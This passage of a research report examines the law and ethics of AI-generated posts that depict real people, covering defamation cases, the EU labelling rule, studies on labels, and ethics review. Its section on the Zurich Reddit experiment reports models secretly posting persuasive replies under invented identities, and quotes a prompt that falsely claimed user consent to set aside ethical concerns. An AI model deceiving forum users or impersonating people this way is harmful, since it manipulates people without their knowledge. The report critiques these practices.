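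The sliding scale is still a sensible rule for synthetic posts, although the objection to it is a good one for novels. A post about a broken dishwasher can stay close to its source, but one about an abortion needs a different age, place and family before anyone publishes it. Researchers can't count on the presumption of fiction, because the Court based it on the nature of a novel.

### Harvey v. Netflix

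The Netflix drama *Baby Reindeer* shows that changing a name may do little to hide a real person's identity when viewers can search the internet. Its creator, Richard Gadd, plays a version of himself, and a woman called Martha stalks him. Viewers searched old social-media posts and found a 2014 tweet about "hanging curtains", a phrase from the series, according to Fortune (2024). The tweet led them to Fiona Harvey, a Scottish lawyer.

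In *Baby Reindeer*, Martha goes to prison as a convicted stalker. The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying, failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away* recounts that Harvey reportedly has no such conviction, and that Netflix executives later conceded she had been the subject of a court order instead. The series opens with the words "This is a true story", whereas Gadd's stage version had claimed only to be based on a true story. Harvey sued in California in June 2024.

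That September, Judge Gary Klausner let Harvey's defamation claim continue. He thought viewers might take the series as fact because of the opening line, and saw a major difference between stalking someone and being convicted of it. He also noted that Netflix may have insisted on the line despite Gadd's concerns, which could show reckless disregard for the truth, according to The Hollywood Reporter's *Netflix Loses Bid to Dismiss Defamation Claim in ‘Baby Reindeer’ Lawsuit* (2024). Klausner also let her claim for emotional distress continue, but dismissed her claims for negligence and for the use of her identity.

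Netflix's appeal stopped a trial planned for May 2025. In October 2026 the appeals court said it had no jurisdiction over the appeal, probably because of a ruling from a year earlier. Netflix had used a California law that lets defendants ask a court early on to throw out weak lawsuits over speech. Defendants who lose such a motion in the Ninth Circuit can no longer appeal immediately, as Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*.

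The case reopened in November 2026, when Harvey filed a longer complaint seeking over $150 million (Patton, 2026, *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint*). She now alleges that Netflix presented the story as true while knowing it was fictional, and she wants the court to revive some of the dismissed claims (Law360, *Netflix Faces Revamped 'Baby Reindeer' Defamation Suit*). The trial is due in May 2027 (C21Media, *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case*). No court has yet decided whether the series defamed her.

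Harvey may still lose, since a jury could find the series close enough to the truth. But her case has already shown that a description can undermine a claim of fiction. A dataset creator who advertises "realistic posts based on true events" is making a mistake similar to Netflix's alleged one. "Invented posts loosely inspired by news stories" would be safer, if accurate.

### False light and the use of someone's identity

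Some false statements about a person are offensive without damaging their reputation. Many American states allow a claim, called false light, for such statements. The defendant must have publicized something false about the claimant that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The Restatement also requires actual malice.

*Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974) concerned a reporter's article about the poverty of a family whose father had died in a bridge collapse. The reporter described the widow's expressionless face and wrote that she wouldn't talk about what had happened, but she hadn't been at home when he called. The Supreme Court upheld her award for false light. Readers probably thought no worse of her for keeping quiet, but the reporter had invented the encounter and presented it as news. A model asked to write a colourful feature about a real family could easily invent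 a similar scene.

Courts in some states, including Texas, Florida and Colorado, have rejected false light claims, mainly because they overlap with defamation and lack some of defamation law's protections for speech. Like the private-facts claim, false light requires wide publicity, so it fits text on a news site better than text in an obscure file.

A separate group of rights covers the use of someone's name or identity, and these apply to plain text because printing a name counts as using it. In *Spahn v. Julian Messner* (1967), New York's highest court upheld an award to the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn over a children's biography full of invented dialogue and wartime heroics. The book was flattering, but a New York statute bars the use of a living person's name for trade without consent, and the publisher had presented fiction as fact. Later New York decisions have kept this rule narrow,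 so an ordinary error in a biography doesn't break it.

Elsewhere the claim usually requires a commercial use, such as an advertisement or a product. Courts give wide latitude to news, novels and films, which would otherwise need permission from everyone they mention. Julia Angwin's complaint about Grammarly fits this kind of right well, because the company put real writers' names on a feature it charged for. The claim would be much harder to make against a free research dataset.

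Courts have protected distinctive voices, as when Ford hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a commercial, but nobody generally owns a writing style. Newer legislation aimed at AI tends to widen this gap. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice, and the NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, covers realistic digital copies of someone's voice or appearance. Neither would cover someone who has a model write a hundred posts in a blogger's style without using the blogger's name. Whether the law should protect style is debatable, because writers learn by imitating one another.

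### Invented quotations and parody

A model that writes in the first person as a real person is inventing quotations, whether or not it uses quotation marks. The leading American case is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had given the journalist Janet Malcolm more than 40 hours of recorded interviews. He sued over several quotations in her article, including one that had him calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", a phrase that wasn't on the tapes.

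In Masson's case, the Supreme Court held that a deliberately altered quotation counts as knowingly false only if the change materially alters the meaning. Masson wanted any deliberate change to a quotation beyond grammar treated as false, but the Court refused because journalists working from notes have to reconstruct what people said. It also rejected the lower court's looser test, which had protected any quotation that was a rational interpretation of what the speaker said. Masson won the right to a trial, but in 1994 a jury found that he hadn't proved actual malice.

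Under this test, many chatbot misquotations are legally harmless. When Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", the meaning stayed the same. A change from "I was suspended" to "I was caught" would be material. If the person never spoke about the matter, there are no original words to compare, so an invented quotation can hardly count as preserving their meaning.

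The Court explained that an invented quotation can hurt someone in two ways. It can contain a false fact, such as a criminal conviction the speaker doesn't have. It can also make the speaker look arrogant or dishonest merely for having said it. People readily believe damaging words that seem to come from the person they damage, because few people confess to things they haven't done. An invented confession is therefore likely to be more convincing than the same accusation written in the third person.

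*Masson* offers some help to people who write openly imaginary speech. The Court accepted that quotation marks don't always mean the words are exact, and gave the example of a work that presents itself as historical fiction. The question is again what a reasonable reader would think. But if readers take the words as real, the person who prompted the model is in a worse position than a careless reporter who may have trusted a bad paraphrase, because someone who asks for an invented confession knows that it is invented.

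German law is stricter. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an invented magazine interview. She didn't have to show that the answers made her look bad, because the right of personality includes control over which statements one makes. In a 1980 case brought by the novelist Heinrich Böll, the Court added that a writer who presents an interpretation of someone's words as a quotation must mark it as an interpretation.

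An AI system has already produced a modern version of the Soraya interview. In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised the first interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher, who hasn't appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. The cover hinted that the interview wasn't real by saying it "sounded deceptively real", and the article eventually revealed that the answers came from an AI system. The publisher dismissed the editor and later paid Schumacher's family €200,000. A disclosure is inadequate if readers reach it only after several pages of convincing answers about a man's health.

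Parody gets far more protection. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) also concerned an invented interview, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken incest with his mother. Small print marked it as a parody. The jury found that nobody could reasonably take it as fact, and the Supreme Court held that, given this finding, a public figure couldn't recover damages for emotional distress either. A label isn't always necessary. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court protected an unlabelled satirical article that invented quotations from a real judge and said the judge had jailed a six-year-old over a book report. Some readers had believed it, but the court asked what a reasonable reader would conclude from the whole article.

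Both targets held public positions, and both texts were absurd. Most synthetic posts in research datasets are deliberately realistic, so they lack the exaggeration that lets readers recognize a parody, and many depict private people.

### The EU's labelling rule

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required some AI-generated text to carry a label since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act that summer, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the labelling duty took effect on time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes an amending regulation that gave makers of existing generative systems until 2 December to meet a separate duty to add machine-readable marks to their output.

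The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the AI system, and covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly to include local matters, with one example being a generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Readers have to see the label when they first encounter the text, so a sentence in the terms of use isn't enough. Fines can reach €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

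Publishers don't need a label if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if a model makes substantial changes after the review. The publisher must also make contact details for the responsible person or organisation easy to find.

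This exception makes sense for newspapers, which would otherwise have to label every article that a model helped tidy up. It also means readers can't treat a missing label as proof that a person wrote the text. If an editor checks a summary honestly but misses an invented quotation, an unlabelled article will misquote a real person.

Several kinds of synthetic text fall outside the duty. The European Commission gives the examples of fantasy novels and a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. By the same logic, Google could argue that an AI Overview isn't "published", because it answers one person's search, even if thousands of people see nearly the same answer. Private individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. So are the outputs of systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but a commercial chatbot was not developed solely for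 research. A training dataset probably falls outside the duty too, because its creator isn't trying to inform the public about the events in it.

The guidelines also make clear that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a text lawful. A labelled article must still comply with data-protection law, which has exemptions for expression, and anyone it defames can still sue. In a defamation case, a label matters only as evidence of how readers would understand the text. OpenAI's warnings helped it in *Walters*, but the reader also had other reasons to doubt the answer.

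### Do labels reduce the harm?

The most relevant experiment on text, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), found that labelling a message as written by an AI or a human expert had no significant effect on how far it changed people's minds, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they meant to share it. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly told them that an expert AI model had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it.

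These messages argued for policies and didn't accuse anyone. The strength of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a label gave readers little reason to discount it. But a confession is worthless as evidence once the reader knows the person never made it. A label might therefore work better on invented confessions than this result suggests.

Two studies of video came closer to testing that. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched either a real recording of an actor or a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation. Some first saw a warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. They then rated the official's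 guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group, who couldn't hear the confession over background noise, gave an average of −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed just over 60% of the deepfake's effect. The deepfake influenced even people who said they believed the warning. The warnings also lowered guilt ratings for the real video, so a guilty person might benefit from claiming that a real recording is fake.

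Each group had only about 40 people, but a first experiment with 175 people also found that warned viewers thought the official guiltier (0.87) than a control group did (−0.40). A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Warned viewers still leaned towards believing she had done it, averaging 1.04.

A good reason to be cautious about these results is that everyone in the videos was fictional, so participants may have treated the fake confession as a clue in a story they were meant to solve. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. People might be more careful about a real neighbour, or less careful if they already disliked that neighbour.

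A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. In it, 1,250 people in Britain read about an invented hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably false considerably lowered viewers' belief in his guilt, but warned viewers still believed it more than people who never saw the video. The politician didn't appear in the video, so seeing his face can't explain the effect. That makes it more plausible that a written accusation would have a similar effect, though the study didn't test one.

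Spearing and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a misleading AI-generated text. A warning that AI systems make mistakes didn't by itself reduce the text's influence, but the warning combined with a later correction eliminated it. This is the most encouraging result for people depicted in synthetic text, and it suggests that publishers should correct specific errors as well as print a general disclaimer.

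The label the AI Act requires is weaker than the warnings in the video studies. It identifies the text as produced by a model, which is also true of many accurate summaries, whereas the specific warnings identified the video as fake. A label reading "The person described never said this" would help the person depicted more than "AI-generated". Participants in the video studies also answered questions within minutes, so the results don't show whether a label prevents lasting damage. Readers might forget the accusation, or they might remember it and forget the label.

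### The nurse example

Truth might defeat a defamation claim, but a true post about a dependence on painkillers could still breach the nurse's privacy, particularly in Europe. Calling the posts fiction would be unconvincing while they keep the article's details. The article contains no statement from the nurse, so under *Masson* a confession can't be defended as a loose paraphrase of the nurse's words. The AI Act probably doesn't require a label on the dataset, but the researcher should still mark every post as invented, inside the text so that any copy includes the warning. The label might make a colleague who recognised the nurse believe the confession a little less, but the colleague would probably still remember it.

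## When does research ethics review apply, and what does it ask?

In the United States, research ethics review mainly covers studies in which researchers interact with people or use private information that identifies them. A researcher who uses a model to write about a stranger in a newspaper article may do neither, so the project may not need review. Some universities have stricter rules. Committees that review such projects tend to focus on how researchers collect the source data, although the model's output may pose the greater risk.

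### The Common Rule

The Common Rule is a set of US federal regulations that protect people in research. It applies to studies conducted or funded by the federal agencies that have adopted it, and many universities hold their other research to similar standards. A company that pays for its own study of social-media posts usually doesn't have to follow it.

The rule covers a project only if it is research and involves a human subject. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A dataset of synthetic posts for testing chatbots would normally count as research, because the people who use it want to learn how chatbots behave in general.

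A human subject is a living person whom the researcher interacts with (for example, by interviewing them or replying to their post) or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them. Information they gave for a specific purpose, such as a medical record, is also private if they could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out.

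Public posts and news reports often fall outside this definition. Someone who posts on an open forum can hardly expect the post to go unseen, and a newspaper article is public by design. If the writer uses a pseudonym, the researcher may also not readily know who they are. Pseudonymity is becoming a weaker reason to exclude posts, because a model can now identify some forum users for a few dollars. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years, and cheap identification is a good reason to do so.

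Even research that reuses private, identifiable information may be exempt. One exemption covers publicly available information. Another covers information that the researcher records in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, provided the researcher doesn't contact the people or try to re-identify them. Exempt studies avoid most of the rule's requirements, including consent, but universities often want someone other than the researcher to confirm that the exemption applies.

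The rule's older definition, which Auburn University's *45 CFR 46.102 Definitions* reproduces, covered a researcher who "obtains" identifiable private information. Since a 2018 change in wording, the definition has also covered a researcher who "generates" it. If a language model correctly infers from someone's posts that they have depression, the researcher has arguably generated private information about them. An invented illness is harder to fit into the definition, which depends on what a real person did or disclosed. The drafters were presumably thinking of things like laboratory results, so a committee might well not apply the new wording to fictional posts.

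### The exclusion for journalism and biography

The Common Rule doesn't treat journalism, biography, oral history and similar work as research when it focuses directly on the specific people it collects information about. The US health department, HHS, explained why in draft guidance in July 2018. A biographer may set out to show that someone doesn't deserve their good reputation, and couldn't write the book if required to minimise harm to that person, as researchers must for their subjects.

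The exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, not the academic field. An anthropologist who interviews villagers to understand the village is generalising from individuals to a group, so the Common Rule still applies. A doctor's report on one patient's unusual illness may be excluded if it draws no wider conclusions.

A historian who has a model summarise press coverage of one mayor for a biography could rely on this exclusion, but a researcher who generates 10,000 posts from crime reports to study how people discuss crime could not, because the aim is to generalise. Invented text also fits the exclusion poorly, since HHS describes the aim of excluded work as an "accurate and evidence-based portrayal" of the people involved. A project outside the exclusion may still not need review, because the rule doesn't apply to research without a human subject.

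### Universities with stricter rules

The University of Warwick's *Ethical approval for research using social media data* requires ethical review for any research that uses data from social-media users, even if the posts are public. A study of open Reddit threads would therefore go to a committee at Warwick, while an American IRB might decline to review it. It is less clear whether a newspaper article about someone counts as that person's data.

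Warwick tells researchers not to quote posts word for word. It also tells them to avoid deceiving online communities, consider asking moderators for permission, and decide whether a deleted post counts as a withdrawal from the study. A model's paraphrase would satisfy the rule on quotations even if someone could still identify the writer from it.

American reviewers can also go beyond the minimum. Teachers College, Columbia University advises IRBs to consider whether posts are truly public and whether disclosure could harm the writers. Researchers have to explain how they will reduce the risk of re-identification, especially if they plan to share the dataset. Coffin (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Social Media*, recommends treating people's online data as private even when anyone can read it. Coffin, who works for a commercial IRB, says it waives consent only if the study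 carries minimal risk, the researchers cannot reasonably obtain consent, and they protect people's privacy. Even then, Coffin wants researchers to consider a public notice or a way to opt out.

Requiring a full review of every project that uses public text would waste a lot of time. A student who counts adjectives in headlines poses no real risk to the people in the news. A short screening form could distinguish that student from someone who plans to publish invented confessions, if it included a question about whether the output would describe a recognisable person.

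### How often researchers seek review

*Approaches to Research Ethics in Health Research on YouTube* (Tanner, Takats and colleagues, 2023) examined 119 public-health studies that analysed public YouTube data and found that only 12.6% had gone to an ethics board. The studies appeared in English-language journals between January 2006 and October 2019. The review excluded studies of other platforms and studies that used YouTube to recruit people or test a treatment.

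| What happened | Studies | Studies with identifying information |
|---|---|---|
| IRB ruled that it was not research on human participants | 12 | 3 |
| IRB approved the study | 3 | 0 |
| Authors decided for themselves that it involved no human participants | 16 | 3 |
| No review sought | 88 | 27 |

So 12 of the 15 studies that went to an IRB turned out not to need its approval. A quarter of those 12 contained identifying information, close to the 31% among studies whose authors hadn't sought review. None of the three approved studies did, and one committee had told the researchers to leave such information out. Three studies are too few to prove that approval protects people, but a ruling that a study falls outside the rules seems unlikely to protect anyone. The definition of identifying information was broad and included video titles, so some of these cases were probably harmless.

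The studies are also too old to show how researchers treat generated text. A 2021 study of papers that used Reddit data similarly found that only 13.9% mentioned a term such as "institutional review board", according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*. Some of the other papers may have had approval without mentioning it.

A community may object to a study even if it has ethical approval. A British team obtained approval to analyse posts from a Reddit forum about schizophrenia, anonymised them and published the results in 2024. The forum's rules required moderators' permission for all research, but the team hadn't sought it. After complaints from members and others, the team retracted the paper and apologised for the distress it had caused.

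### Reviewing what the model writes

An ethics committee can approve a careful plan for collecting public posts without learning that a model will rewrite them as confessions. Researchers can also completely change the output without changing how they collect the data. Changing the prompt from "summarise this article" to "write as the person in this article" leaves the source and storage the same but greatly increases the risk to the person depicted.

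The Common Rule may encourage this narrow focus. Under the rule, IRBs are supposed to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. That makes sense for findings that might one day influence a law, but it shouldn't stop a committee from considering the harm a published post could do to the person it describes, because that harm comes from the research itself.

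Computing conferences ask researchers to complete ethics checklists when they submit papers. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major language technology conferences, asks whether an ethics board approved the "data collection protocol". Other parts of its checklist are more relevant to generated text. They list fake profiles as a possible risk, and researchers should discuss the possible harms if people in their data can be identified through a search. Under the guidance, researchers with ethics approval still need to discuss their project's effects on society. But none of the questions is specifically about false statements that a model might generate about a real person.

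The checklist at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks about risks to "study participants". *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) states in its checklist response that the work involved no research with human subjects beyond the use of existing data. That answer fits the question, but generated text can depict people who never took part in a study.

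Another problem is that researchers may not complete these forms carefully. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analysed 73,922 checklist responses from EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference, and found that 53% of authors dismissed possible risks or social impacts of their work. Some were surely right to, since a paper on faster grammar software, for example, may pose no obvious risk to anyone. It also found logical contradictions in 6% of the checklists, which suggests that some authors filled them in quickly.

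*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) and *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) both describe models that imitate real users of X, and both acknowledge that the users hadn't explicitly consented to this and that others could attribute fabricated posts to them. Acknowledging these problems is useful, but an ethics committee could have done more about them before the models were built.

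The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) has published ethics guidelines since 2002. The latest version mentioned in its August notice, *Ethics in Internet Research Roundtable* (2026), is 3.0, from 2019. That version covers AI and every stage of a research project, so its principles extend to what researchers release. However, it came out three years before ChatGPT, when few researchers could have used a model to write hundreds of convincing posts in a stranger's voice.

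Ethics review can cover the generation step. Columbia University's IRB approved the creation of "digital twins", models that answer surveys as particular people would, for *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). The researchers had recruited and surveyed those people, so the project clearly involved human subjects. A team that built similar twins from public posts might not have needed IRB approval.

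### The Zurich experiment

The best-known dispute over ethics review of generated text concerns r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted replies written by language models to test how persuasive they were.

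The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the experiment. Models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model compared them in pairs until one was left. A semi-automated account posted that reply after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes, to make it look like a person's reply. A researcher checked each reply for harmful or unethical content.

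In the personalised version, a model read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt, which told the model to look for clues such as mentions of college, regional slang, local sports teams and the forums someone visited. The prompt also said that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The users had not consented and didn't know about the experiment.

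| Version | What the model used | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the guessed traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community style | The post, after training on past replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | n/a | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, seems to have made little or no measurable difference. The personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

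The comparison with humans is less reliable than these figures make it look. The researchers randomly divided posts among the three versions, but human users chose which posts to answer. The team also replied to 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because it left out posts that were later deleted. If people who had changed their minds were more likely or less likely than others to delete their posts, the rates would be wrong. A delta is also a public gesture on a forum and doesn't prove a lasting change of opinion.

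Many of the replies were written under invented identities. According to the moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. They labelled the comments with a model and checked a sample of 100 for this measure.

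### What the committee advised

The experiment had been through ethics review. A university spokesperson told The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty committee had reviewed a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee called one of the project's four studies, which involved chatbots in online forums, "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own work.

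The researchers didn't follow the advice about the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI content. They told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject's importance justified breaking the rules. The moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers had mentioned a provision that let them apply for approval of a group of studies before settling the details of each. The moderators thought this provision was open to abuse, and the experiment supports their concern.

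The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, asking it to apologise publicly and oppose publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. But it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and replied that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

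The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The university then said it would investigate in detail and that the researchers had decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

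The researchers had a reasonable case for a field experiment. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts and no live users, but that method can't show whether someone would change their mind during a real conversation. The researchers' failure to ask the moderators for permission is much harder to defend. The moderators say they would have refused, which may explain why nobody asked but doesn't justify it. The researchers could have looked for a community willing to take part.

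### Text aimed at people and text about them

The Zurich experiment mainly concerned text aimed at real people, whereas this report mostly covers text that describes real people or speaks for them. Under the Common Rule, replying to someone to change their mind is an interaction, so a federally funded American team would have needed an IRB to approve the study and waive consent. Writing about the same person without contacting them might need no review.

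The profiles generated in the experiment were text about real people. Each stated a user's likely ethnicity and politics, based on posts the user had written for other reasons. If the researchers had published the profiles and never replied to anyone, they might have avoided review more easily while exposing people more.

Manual review of synthetic posts before release can also fail. In this case, a researcher looked at every reply and still let through a false account of being sexually abused as a teenager. People who have worked on a project for months may stop noticing what would shock an outsider. Written criteria, such as a ban on invented crimes and illnesses, would help, as would a reader from outside the team.

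Text generated for a study can remain available after the study is withdrawn. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed then analysed. They considered their work exempt from IRB review because the posts were "non-human" and identified nobody. Yet by their count, 46.1% of the comments referred to identity traits, which they define as traits of the person receiving the reply. Their study is useful and probably did those recipients no harm. They suggest that future guidelines may need to include consultation with communities, disclosure of AI authorship and a ban on impersonating identities in forums for debate.

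### The nurse example

An American IRB might well decide that the project has no human subject, since the article is public and the researcher never contacts the nurse. The researcher should ask for a review anyway, because the posts attribute a crime and an illness to someone colleagues would recognise. The committee needs to see the exact prompt, all ten draft posts and the plan for collecting the article.

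The application should begin by explaining why the study needs a real event. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* argues that proving a simulation of social-media users is realistic requires real users' data. That is a good reason to use real posts when a study compares a model's imitations with what people wrote, but this researcher has no posts by the nurse to compare with the invented ones. If the aim is to test how software handles workplace confessions, an invented worker at an invented hospital would work just as well.

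If the committee agrees that the project needs this event, the researcher should list the facts that will change, including the nurse's job, the hospital and the missing medicines. The researcher should remove the confessions and the dependence on painkillers, because changing the setting would not make them true. Someone outside the project should check every post against the list.

The researcher should then test whether the changes work by giving all ten posts together to a model with web search and to a person who follows local news. That person shouldn't be anyone at the hospital, because the test could spread the story. If either finds the article, the town or the nurse, the researcher should rewrite the posts and test them again. The application should also set a date for repeating the test with newer models.

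Even after a successful test, the file shouldn't be open to everyone. Researchers could apply for access, state their purpose and agree not to share the posts or try to identify anyone. The university should keep a list of who has a copy so that it can reach them later.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people usually have no way to see or correct a model's simulation of them. The dataset should therefore include a contact for complaints at the university's ethics office, so that the nurse doesn't have to argue with the person who wrote the prompt. The nurse should be able to complain through a representative and without explaining what happened at the hospital.

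Finally, the application should explain how the researcher would withdraw the posts. If the university receives a credible complaint, it could suspend access within a day or two while it investigates. If it upholds the complaint, it should delete all ten posts and ask everyone on the list to do the same. It can't recall every copy, so the committee should settle its doubts before release. The researcher should also agree to return to the committee before changing the prompt, the source article or who has access.

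## Does posting in public amount to consent to be imitated?

People who post in public know that strangers can read, quote and argue with their posts. That is weak evidence that they would let a model write new posts in their voice. But consent isn't always the right test, since mocking a politician doesn't require the politician's permission.

### Three views of public speech

Many researchers and free-speech advocates treat public speech as open to anyone who wants to study it, reuse it or make fun of it. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) gives the researchers' usual reason, that observing public behaviour doesn't require consent. Free-speech advocates worry more about censorship. John Coleman (2026) of FIRE, an American free-speech group, calls AI "an expressive tool" whose users keep their constitutional rights, and warns lawmakers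 not to stop people from criticising those in power. A consent requirement would let senators block unflattering imitations of themselves.

The argument that posting in public amounts to consent to be imitated is strong for senators but weaker as a rule for everyone, because it treats imitation as a kind of observation. Unlike a quotation, which reports what a person wrote, a generated post adds something the person never wrote, and readers may blame them for it.

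Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, holds that information carries the norms of the setting where people shared it. In her theory, contextual integrity, those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what conditions it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects the doctor to use the information for treatment. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and the conditions have changed. A mother who describes her exhaustion on a parents' forum expects other parents, and perhaps a few strangers, to read her post, but she doesn't expect a researcher to use it to generate fifty synthetic confessions by exhausted mothers.

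In *Privacy in Public?*, Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya explain why such expectations fail so often online. People can read a post without knowing its circumstances, for example that the writer was joking with a friend and had three followers at the time. Combining posts can also upset people who didn't mind each one separately. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) analysed reactions to AI search tools that had compiled details about students, and found that commenters felt helpless even though many of the details were already public. People who comment on an alarming story are probably more alarmed than most, so this doesn't show how common the feeling is.

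Some evidence suggests that people judge information roughly as Nissenbaum describes. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study in which participants rated, from 0 to 100, how appropriate it would be to share someone's ChatGPT history. The ratings depended heavily on who would receive the history and why. Consent and anonymisation raised the ratings, but didn't fully offset a sensitive combination of recipient and purpose.

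The theory is harder to apply to imitation, because the practice is too new to have settled norms. Asking people what they would accept doesn't establish those norms. *Position* (2025), a critique of how AI researchers use the theory, points out that survey preferences aren't norms in Nissenbaum's sense. She wants norms to serve the purpose of the setting and warns that existing ones may reflect "the oppressive victories of some interests over others".

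A third view is that putting words in someone's mouth wrongs them even if it reveals nothing private. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) argues that people who agree to the use of their data haven't agreed to be simulated. It uses the term "shadow twin" for a model of a person's thinking built without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. In one invented case, a designer called Maya has an AI double that answers her messages and softens objections she would have stated directly. Her colleagues learn nothing private about her but come to believe she agreed with them.

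This view best explains what is wrong with a damaging invented post that contains only public facts. Taken strictly, it would also make historical novels and most political impressions wrong. A more moderate version is easier to defend. It holds that the wrong is greatest when readers could take the words as the person's own and the person has no public role that others need to be free to criticise.

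### What users say they expect

Williams, Burnap and Sloan surveyed 564 Twitter users in Britain for *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research* (2017), and about 80% agreed that they would expect researchers to ask for consent before publishing their tweets in academic work. Most were also fairly unconcerned about universities using their data, so users who expect to be asked don't necessarily object. In a survey of 268 Twitter users by Fiesler and Proferes (2018), nearly two thirds thought researchers shouldn't use tweets without permission.

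Neither survey used a random sample, and the platform has since changed its name, owner and rules. The questions were about real tweets, and hardly anyone could generate convincing new ones at the time. The surveys are good evidence that users in the 2010s didn't think posting amounted to consent, but they provide little evidence of what users thought about imitation.

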